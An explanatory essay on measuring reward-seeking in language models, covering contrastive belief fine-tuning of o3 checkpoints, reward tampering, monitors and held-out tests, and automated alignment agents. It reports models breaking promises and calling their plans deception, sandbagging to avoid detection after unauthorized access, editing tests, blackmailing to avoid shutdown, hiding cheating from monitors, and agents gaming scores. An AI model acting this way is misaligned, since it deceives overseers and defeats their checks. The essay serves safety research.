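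These results are suggestive, but in its reasoning the model considered almost every interpretation of the prompt, often repeatedly, including what the testers might want it to think. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, signs that the model suspected a test rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late checkpoints of this training run. A model that suspects a test may choose the answer it thinks the testers hope to see, so its answer reveals little about what it would do otherwise.

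### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this problem by fine-tuning on documents to put the conflict into the model's parameters instead of the prompt. They use "belief" to mean information that the model both recalls when asked and acts on.

A Python programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line form called a comprehension, and the program works either way. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic graders reward comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wants loops. A language model expands this description into thousands of memos, articles and transcripts. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss. A second copy trains on matching documents in which the graders reward loops and the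 leadership wants comprehensions. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about the graders and half about the leadership.

Both copies then receive the same programming tasks. Let R be the share of valid answers that use comprehensions. The grader gap is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, leadership prefers loops) − R(grader prefers loops, leadership prefers comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

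The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, because a model could imitate such a demonstration. The researchers included an opposing party because, when they taught a model only one party's preference, the model often assumed that others shared it. For example, one model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and so used comprehensions.

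For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate R with its log-odds, log[R / (1 − R)], so that a rate near 0% or 100% doesn't limit how far the measure can shift. Suppose that the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by g, the leadership's shifts them by d, and the two effects add up. If b is the model's log-odds without either influence, the first copy ends up at b + g − d and the second at b − g + d. The gap is therefore 2(g − d). A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or follows both equally, and a growing gap could mean that the grader's influence is rising or the leadership's is falling.

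Other comparisons in the study help with this ambiguity. Besides the leadership, the researchers set the grader against the users of coding assistants and a fictional European law on code style, which they expected to matter little. They also set the leadership, the users and the law against each other.

### The grader's influence during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities-focused run of o3. They used three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They combined each choice with six pairs of parties, in two directions per pair, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

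On average, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Users did not lose influence relative to European law and may have gained some, so falling interest in users is unlikely to explain why the grader gained on them. (This assumes that European law had little influence throughout.)

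The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but it gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool, so it can finish only by breaking the promise. The documents now stated either that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while the leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

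| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing which party wanted what multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

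The 87% rate is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest. It already behaved as if finishing was what counted, and learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than it originally had after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about promises made honesty more prominent in both cases.

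In one run, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint stopped. It then made the promise, used the tool, and described its own plan as deception. Few runs are this explicit, so the study relies on the gap rather than on what the model writes.

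The rise varied by task. On short programming tasks and the promise task, the statistical analysis gave a probability of at least 99% that the gap had grown against every opponent. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown against users was 17%, so it probably shrank. Ten of the 14 task sets placed the coding in situations such as disabling an oversight monitor. Across their 30 comparisons with the grader, three per set, the probability of a rise exceeded 95% in 20. The researchers don't know why some settings show a smaller rise, but they suggest that these settings may provoke less reward-seeking or may not lead the model to recall the documents.

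### Tests of the measure

No one knows what o3 pursues, so Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it succeeded for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully overcome this. The researchers caution that a small amount of fine-tuning probably creates superficial preferences, which may be easier to detect than those acquired over a long training run.

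A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks that a model could pass by editing the test files. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 (an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), had learned to do so. On short tasks where the style was comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

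The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning only to edit tests doesn't explain why these models changed their code style. Something they had learned while cheating carried over to other preferences of the grader. But the experiment compared them with the original models, not with models that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on tests they couldn't edit. The o3 run suggests that reinforcement learning alone can widen the gap, so part of the rise to 86 may be unrelated to cheating.

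The trend in o3 may have other explanations. One is that later checkpoints mentioned the fictional preferences, almost always the grader's, more often in their reasoning. The gap still appeared to grow when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, but this kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added task sets. These more frequent mentions may not be a flaw in the measurement, since a model that thinks about graders more often may be more reward-seeking for that reason. Another possible explanation is that the idea of a grader is closer to programming than the idea of a user is. The researchers propose testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not yet done so.

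Each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, and the final rates fell within 4 points of each other. This spread probably understates the variation, because any two of the five copies shared more than 80% of their training documents.

Højmark and colleagues got different results when they stated the conflict in the prompt, which would take far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Both o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow with training. When the conflict appeared in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. The results were also unstable. With the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points over its two opponents. When the researchers added one line encouraging the model to think about being tested, the gaps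 became −9 and −5.

The researchers conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints, partly because the ranking contradicts their expectation that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning, which is the claim under investigation. The prompt method had also passed a validation test by recovering preferences that the researchers planted by instruction. But they have independent reasons to distrust it here, because the late checkpoint reasoned more about tests and was generally worse at following instructions. Still, they had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively before their preferred method worked reliably, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

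### Grader awareness in other models

Researchers have so far used the method to measure a trend in only one training run, but Højmark and colleagues collect several related signs from 2026 system cards, the reports that laboratories publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that versions of the model from early in training speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

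The card for Claude Fable 5 describes an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned, so the model was using that representation. This doesn't show that it valued the grader's approval, because an honest programmer who forgot that there were tests might also pass fewer of them.

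In another case, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to avoid being caught, which a model pursuing only the highest score would not have done. It may have done this to keep the rest of its score or for some other purpose.

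*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, describes Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking requires this awareness, but a model could think about its grader and then ignore it.

### Tampering with reward and Turner's forecasts

Turner's main experimental evidence that models don't pursue reward for itself is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024). Denison and colleagues trained a Claude model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with flattery, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its own reward. Turner cites 8 edits in 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 in 32,768, including 7 in which the model also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit.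 Both rates are below 0.2%.

Turner thinks this confirms his view, since a model that wanted reward above all would have edited the code nearly every time. The result is strong evidence against a dominant desire for reward in that model, but the model dates from 2024, before the large increase in reinforcement learning that produced o3. Turner also acknowledges that tampering is only one way of pursuing reward. A model can choose ordinary actions because they earn reward, and in 2025 he wrote that nobody knew how to test for this reliably.

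In the same year he published two forecasts and the conditions that would prove him wrong. The first is that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He would concede if a credible published result met all the requirements in the table.

| Requirement | Closest result from 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations of reward-seeking | The rising grader gap in o3 | Largely, although measuring it took further fine-tuning |
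| Given a clear choice, the model takes reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in diverse settings | The late o3 checkpoint following the reward hint instead of the instruction | No, since this is a single toy setting |
| The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, not just to find an unintended solution | Redwood's models editing test files | Arguable, but not as part of such a choice |

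The late checkpoint's 87% exceeds Turner's threshold, but it measures something different. Breaking the promise both finished the task and earned the reward the model expected, so the model gave up honesty but still completed the task. In the style experiments, the code could work either way. No single result comes close to meeting all three requirements, so Turner's first forecast stands.

His second forecast would fail only if the first failed and there was also evidence that stories about AI in the training text were not the cause. One way to show this would be to replicate the result in a model that had never read about AI. None of the 2026 studies tried this, although it matters to the dispute. If o3 follows graders because it has read that clever AI systems do, the cause is mainly its earlier training, not the reward.

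Turner's requirements are also stricter than his own definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only whether a model chooses reward over the task. A model could reliably do that without ever touching the code that computes the reward. He could therefore win his bet even if models came to pursue their graders in the ways that worry developers most. The grader gap is an attempt at the test he said was missing, and its result falls outside what his forecasts cover.

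### What each view can explain

The rival view can explain how a model could learn to follow its grader even if it was rarely rewarded for cheating. *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which OpenAI published, studied the same kind of training in o3 and found that the model reasoned more and more about how tasks were graded or overseen. This happened in capability tests, alignment tests, and games. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as stating that successful reward hacking remained very low in all the training environments over the period they studied.

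If so, a model that cared about the task and one that cared about the grader would have earned nearly the same reward, giving inductive bias more influence over which one training produced. Redwood's two models also ended up far apart, at 86 and 15 points, although both had learned to edit tests. Someone who looked only at which policy earned the most reward would not have predicted that difference.

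But the direction of the change fits poorly with Turner's comparison of reward to the blue walls of a robot's training room, because in o3 the grader stood out. One reason may be that the walls accompany reward in one room, whereas satisfying the grader earns reward in every environment. Suppose training covers 50 kinds of task, and each step strengthens a habit specific to its task by 1 unit and a general habit of working out the grading criteria by 0.1. After one step on each kind of task, every specific habit has gained 1 unit and the general habit has gained 5.

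This accounts for the grader's advantage over walls but not over users, because working out what the user wants is also useful in every task. An advantage over users requires either that the grader's scores sometimes differ from what the user wants, or that the training tasks contain clearer signs of the grader than of any user. Both are plausible in programming tasks, which usually come with tests and rarely with a real person. The first explanation belongs to the proxy view and matches Christiano and Finnveden's argument that a policy of anticipating the grader will tend to score slightly higher. The second concerns how a learner generalizes from the environments it has seen, so it belongs to the rival view. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. It would help to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without errors in the grader, and compare the grader's advantage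 over users in each.

The model may also be using the grader as a clue to what the task is. *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes how the late o3 model often found an interpretation in which its developers had wanted the misaligned action, almost as if it were writing its own inoculation prompt. That would be closer to a convenient misreading of the task than to a desire for reward. This explanation fits some runs poorly, such as the one in which the model called its own plan a deception.

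The gap also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval in itself or seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding changes to its other goals, because the model would behave the same way under supervision in either case. Only the first case would support the strongest version of the proxy view, in which the model comes to aim at reward itself. In the second, the model would have some other goal, possibly one that didn't come from any error in the reward, and its good scores would hide that goal.

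In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that the late checkpoint probably wanted reward for its own sake. They reason that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unlikely to follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would expose its misconduct to developers, who could then train it away. Another participant replies that the model had never been trained to appear well behaved, and that it might also reason, correctly, that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over one small cheat. That participant concludes that nobody can tell which kind of model this was.

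After safety training, the o3 that OpenAI released followed the reward hint less often than the late checkpoint did. The same participant thinks part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising traps, and points out that the released o3 still cheated on real tasks. The grader-gap study measured only checkpoints from before safety training, so it can't show whether the released model had stopped following its grader or had learned that graders also check for this behaviour.

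## Whether judging methods by measured results brings the proxy back

If inductive bias largely decides what a model values, developers should choose training methods by the values those methods tend to produce. Turner proposes something like this, but he doesn't know which rewards would work. Developers could try to find out by training models with several methods, testing them, and keeping the method whose models behave best. But a test can rank models differently from the way the developers would, so keeping whatever scores well selects for the test's errors as well as for good values. On this argument, the rival view only moves the proxy from the training signal to the choice of method, and checking the first test with a second one raises the same question about the second.

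Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides an example of such a choice. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such scenarios.

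| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, with an assistant that resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

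The test could not separate the last two datasets, but a broader automated assessment could, and the copy trained on advice did best on it. Kutasov and colleagues also had a reason to prefer the advice data that didn't depend on either score. The data was so unlike the test that it could hardly improve the result by teaching the test's own scenarios. Although it took a second test to show that this reasoning was sound, the regress argument is too strong if it assumes that developers know nothing about a method except its score.

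### How much pressure a choice applies

One reply is that choosing among a few methods is a very weak form of optimization. Under the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, the divergence is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 candidate methods and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Suppose that one method in 1,000 produces a model that always gets the top score by gaming the test. Developers would pick such a method 1.6% of the time if they compared 16 methods drawn at random, and 63% of the time if they compared 1,000.

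Choosing the method with the highest test score tends to overstate how good that method is, even when the choice does no harm. If 150 methods were equally good, and each method's model independently had a 50% chance of passing each of 200 test questions, the luckiest model would pass about 59% of them. Choosing its method would do the developers no harm, but they would be wrong to expect 59% on new questions.

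The comparison with gradient training is loose. In reinforcement learning, the divergence in nats measures how far training has changed a model's answers, while here it measures how far the test has changed which method the developers use, and one can't be converted into the other. Gradient descent can also build up a behaviour over thousands of steps, each in a direction that raises the score, whereas choosing among finished models can only select one that some method would have produced anyway.

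The formula can also understate the pressure, since it assumes the candidates are independent draws from a fixed pool, while developers usually modify whatever worked last time. Suppose they try ten variations, keep the best, try ten variations on that, and continue for 15 rounds. The formula gives 4.0 nats for the 150 candidates they tested. But each round adds 1.4 nats, so the 15 rounds total 21 nats. The pool itself was also filtered by measured results, because most methods a developer considers come from papers that reported good results on somebody's test.

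A similar argument applies to reward itself. Turner's essay is about what reward does within a training run, but researchers design the algorithm for that run, and they tend to keep algorithms whose policies earn a lot of reward on many tasks. If policies that optimize for reward earn more of it than policies with narrower goals, researchers could be selecting for reward optimizers without intending to. One critic of Turner guessed that Dreamer, an algorithm built to perform well across many domains, would produce agents that pursue the cheese more single-mindedly than the ones Langosco and colleagues trained in their maze.

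Turner agreed that this selection was worth pointing out, but he recalled concluding that it was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. The small number of algorithms that researchers compare supports his conclusion, as does the underdetermination he describes within a single run. If the cheese is always in the corner, algorithms that produce corner-seekers score as well as those that produce cheese-seekers. Moving the cheese separates those two, but it doesn't separate a cheese-seeker from an agent that wants reward. That would take a task in which the agent can get the reward without the cheese, and researchers who noticed such a task would probably treat it as a bug.

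### Tests kept out of training

Developers can also use a test only to accept or reject finished models. Matt MacDermott, in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this differs in kind from training on the test. Suppose 10% of developers' ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the values the developers intended. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but that a small change to any misaligned model's parameters would let it pass.

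If the developers add the test to the loss, MacDermott expects about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, because training will make the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. If they instead hold the test back, discard every model that fails and try another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned, since out of 100 ideas, 9 lead to aligned models that pass and 9 to misaligned models that pass. The developers would need to train five or six models on average to get one that passes. The test stays informative because training has not made misaligned models better at passing it.

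MacDermott concedes that real developers don't sample ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score rather than just a passing one. He expects this to cause much less overfitting than gradient descent does, mainly because that has been the general experience in machine learning.

The calculation also requires ideas to succeed or fail independently, and a commenter on his post doubts that they do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who kept going until a model passed would always get one eventually, and it would be aligned 10% of the time, no better than if they had trained on the test. They could still judge a passing model by how many failures came before it, though. Its chance of being aligned would be 50% if it passed at the first attempt, 10% after one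 failure, and about 1% after two. MacDermott replies that testing helps when some ideas work and others don't, which he thinks is likely even if alignment turns out to be easy.

Another commenter points out that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned. If it raised the share from 10% to 60%, the developers would be better off than with MacDermott's 50%, even if they could no longer use the test to identify the aligned models.

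Researchers disagree about how far to train models on measures of their reasoning or internal activations. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects their arguments. Its title refers to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues there that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, so nobody should rule out training on these measures without evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such methods, argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

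Bronson Schoen thinks developers most need to keep some detector that they don't train against. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check its activations. If they also train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they may only have taught the model to hide them. Nanda answers that developers can measure activations in many different ways. If they train against a fixed probe (a small classifier that reads activations), they can probably train a new probe that still works. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which could remove anything that a probe might read.

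The experiments the essay describes support neither a ban nor general permission. OpenAI researchers penalized a coding model whenever a monitor flagged signs of cheating in its reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. But that monitor had no access to the model's actions, so the model could avoid the penalty just by hiding its intention. Researchers at FAR.AI used lie detectors to help label training data. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also helped, as did DPO. These results fit the loophole experiment, in which some imperfect monitors kept the rate of cheating near zero and others failed.

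The essay favours training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation. How well this works depends on whether the two sets miss the same problems. If the reserved test would catch 90% of the misaligned models that got past the training measure, it is still a good test. If both rely on the same kind of judge, and the model has learned to persuade that judge, the reserved test may catch almost none, even though no gradient came from it.

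### Theory and model internals

Developers who understand how a method works might be able to avoid behavioural tests, but they would still have to measure something. A theorem can support a method without anyone having tried many others. For example, the bound on a quantilizer's expected harm follows from the quantilizer's definition. But developers still have to estimate the harm that the base distribution does, which is easier than measuring how the proxy fails under strong optimization.

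The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for training strategies that rely on differences in mechanism. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a model that predicts sensor readings. Normally the predicted readings are coherent because the sensors reflect a coherent world, but if someone tampers with the sensors, the readings are coherent because someone designed them to look that way. Similarly, the coding assistant's tests could pass because the software works or because the assistant replaced them. A method that could tell these mechanisms apart would not need a grader that recognizes every kind of tampering.

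Such a method would still have to report which mechanism it found, and that report could be wrong. The same applies to the more ambitious idea of finding a model's internal representation of working software and making that the model's goal. Developers would need further measurements to show that they had found "working software" and not "software that passes tests", and they would be tempted to improve their methods until those measurements looked right. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* mentions that researchers could use misalignment detectors this way, iterating or even training against them to find ways of removing misalignment. It adds that this would be more useful with a more robust detector.

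Inspecting a model can make the regress less damaging, though it doesn't end it, because an activation probe and a behavioural test may fail for different reasons. In MacDermott's example, one test raised the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%. A second test that was equally accurate and erred independently would raise it to 90%. Every test is a proxy, but that doesn't determine how often several tests are wrong about the same model.

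### When agents search for methods

The reply that developers choose among only a few methods is becoming weaker, because AI agents can now propose and test methods themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger search, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 training methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. An agent's model calls cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers who supplied ideas for comparison earned $150 an hour.

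For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a program to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and submitted the trained model for scoring on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the model's share of the possible improvement was calculated. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero.

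Chen and colleagues say that each winner was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, and note that taking the best of so many noisy results biases its score upwards. The best-of-n formula gives 4.0 nats for 150 independent draws, but these methods were far from independent because the agents copied and extended each other's code and mostly settled on one approach for each failure. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

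The researchers checked for overfitting in stages. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were scored on but never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected programs that used benchmark data. The researchers also kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods, so it could no longer give an unbiased estimate for that method. To get one, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and judges its conduct. They did not use Petri to select anything in these experiments, and the chosen methods did better on it than the untrained model for almost every failure.

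This design answers the regress argument fairly well for the failures it covers. The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. One team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's winning method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones. Three larger teams each worked on one benchmark for resisting harmful requests, and their winning methods had average gains close to zero on unseen benchmarks.

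Higher scores also stopped predicting better behaviour. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri rates conduct from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
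| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle-ranked method already achieved nearly all the improvement. For deception, the difference between that method and the winner is within the margin of error, so the audit shows a plateau but not the decline that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Chen and colleagues caution that eight methods are too few to show whether the gains level off. The small models may also have had little room left to improve.

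The agents sometimes exploited the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score, and one such attempt reached the top three for the failure it targeted. In other attempts, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor could recognize.

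In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misconduct in a model with 32 billion parameters. This time Petri supplied the score, so it could no longer serve as a separate test. The highest-scoring submission reached 48, on a scale where 20 could mean that every kind of misconduct had improved by about a fifth of the possible amount. The researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests, as did every other submission that scored above 22, the best score among those that passed every check. Without the check for refusals, the search would have chosen a model that looked more than twice as safe, partly because it was less helpful.

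The search also put pressure on the checks. The winner only just met the limit on refusals, as one would expect if the search pushes toward higher scores until a check stops it. In the main experiments, detailed instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Those losses were still within the statistical margin that the check allowed. Another check, used in the larger experiments, rejected models that showed more signs of recognizing a test. It looked for those signs only in the conversation, so it could miss a model that behaved well because it expected to be graded but didn't say so.

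In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version still leaves the decision to benchmarks or evaluations instead of open-ended human judgment, but calls them "pre-specified" rather than "objective". The new wording is more accurate, because people have to decide what a benchmark should measure. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

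In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research that has no such benchmarks. They argue that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard for people to judge, and that automated work on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then become confident in a misaligned model, even if no agent intended to deceive them. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that researchers already know how to measure. For a failure nobody has thought of yet, the agents would have no score to improve, and the developers would have no held-out test to catch it.
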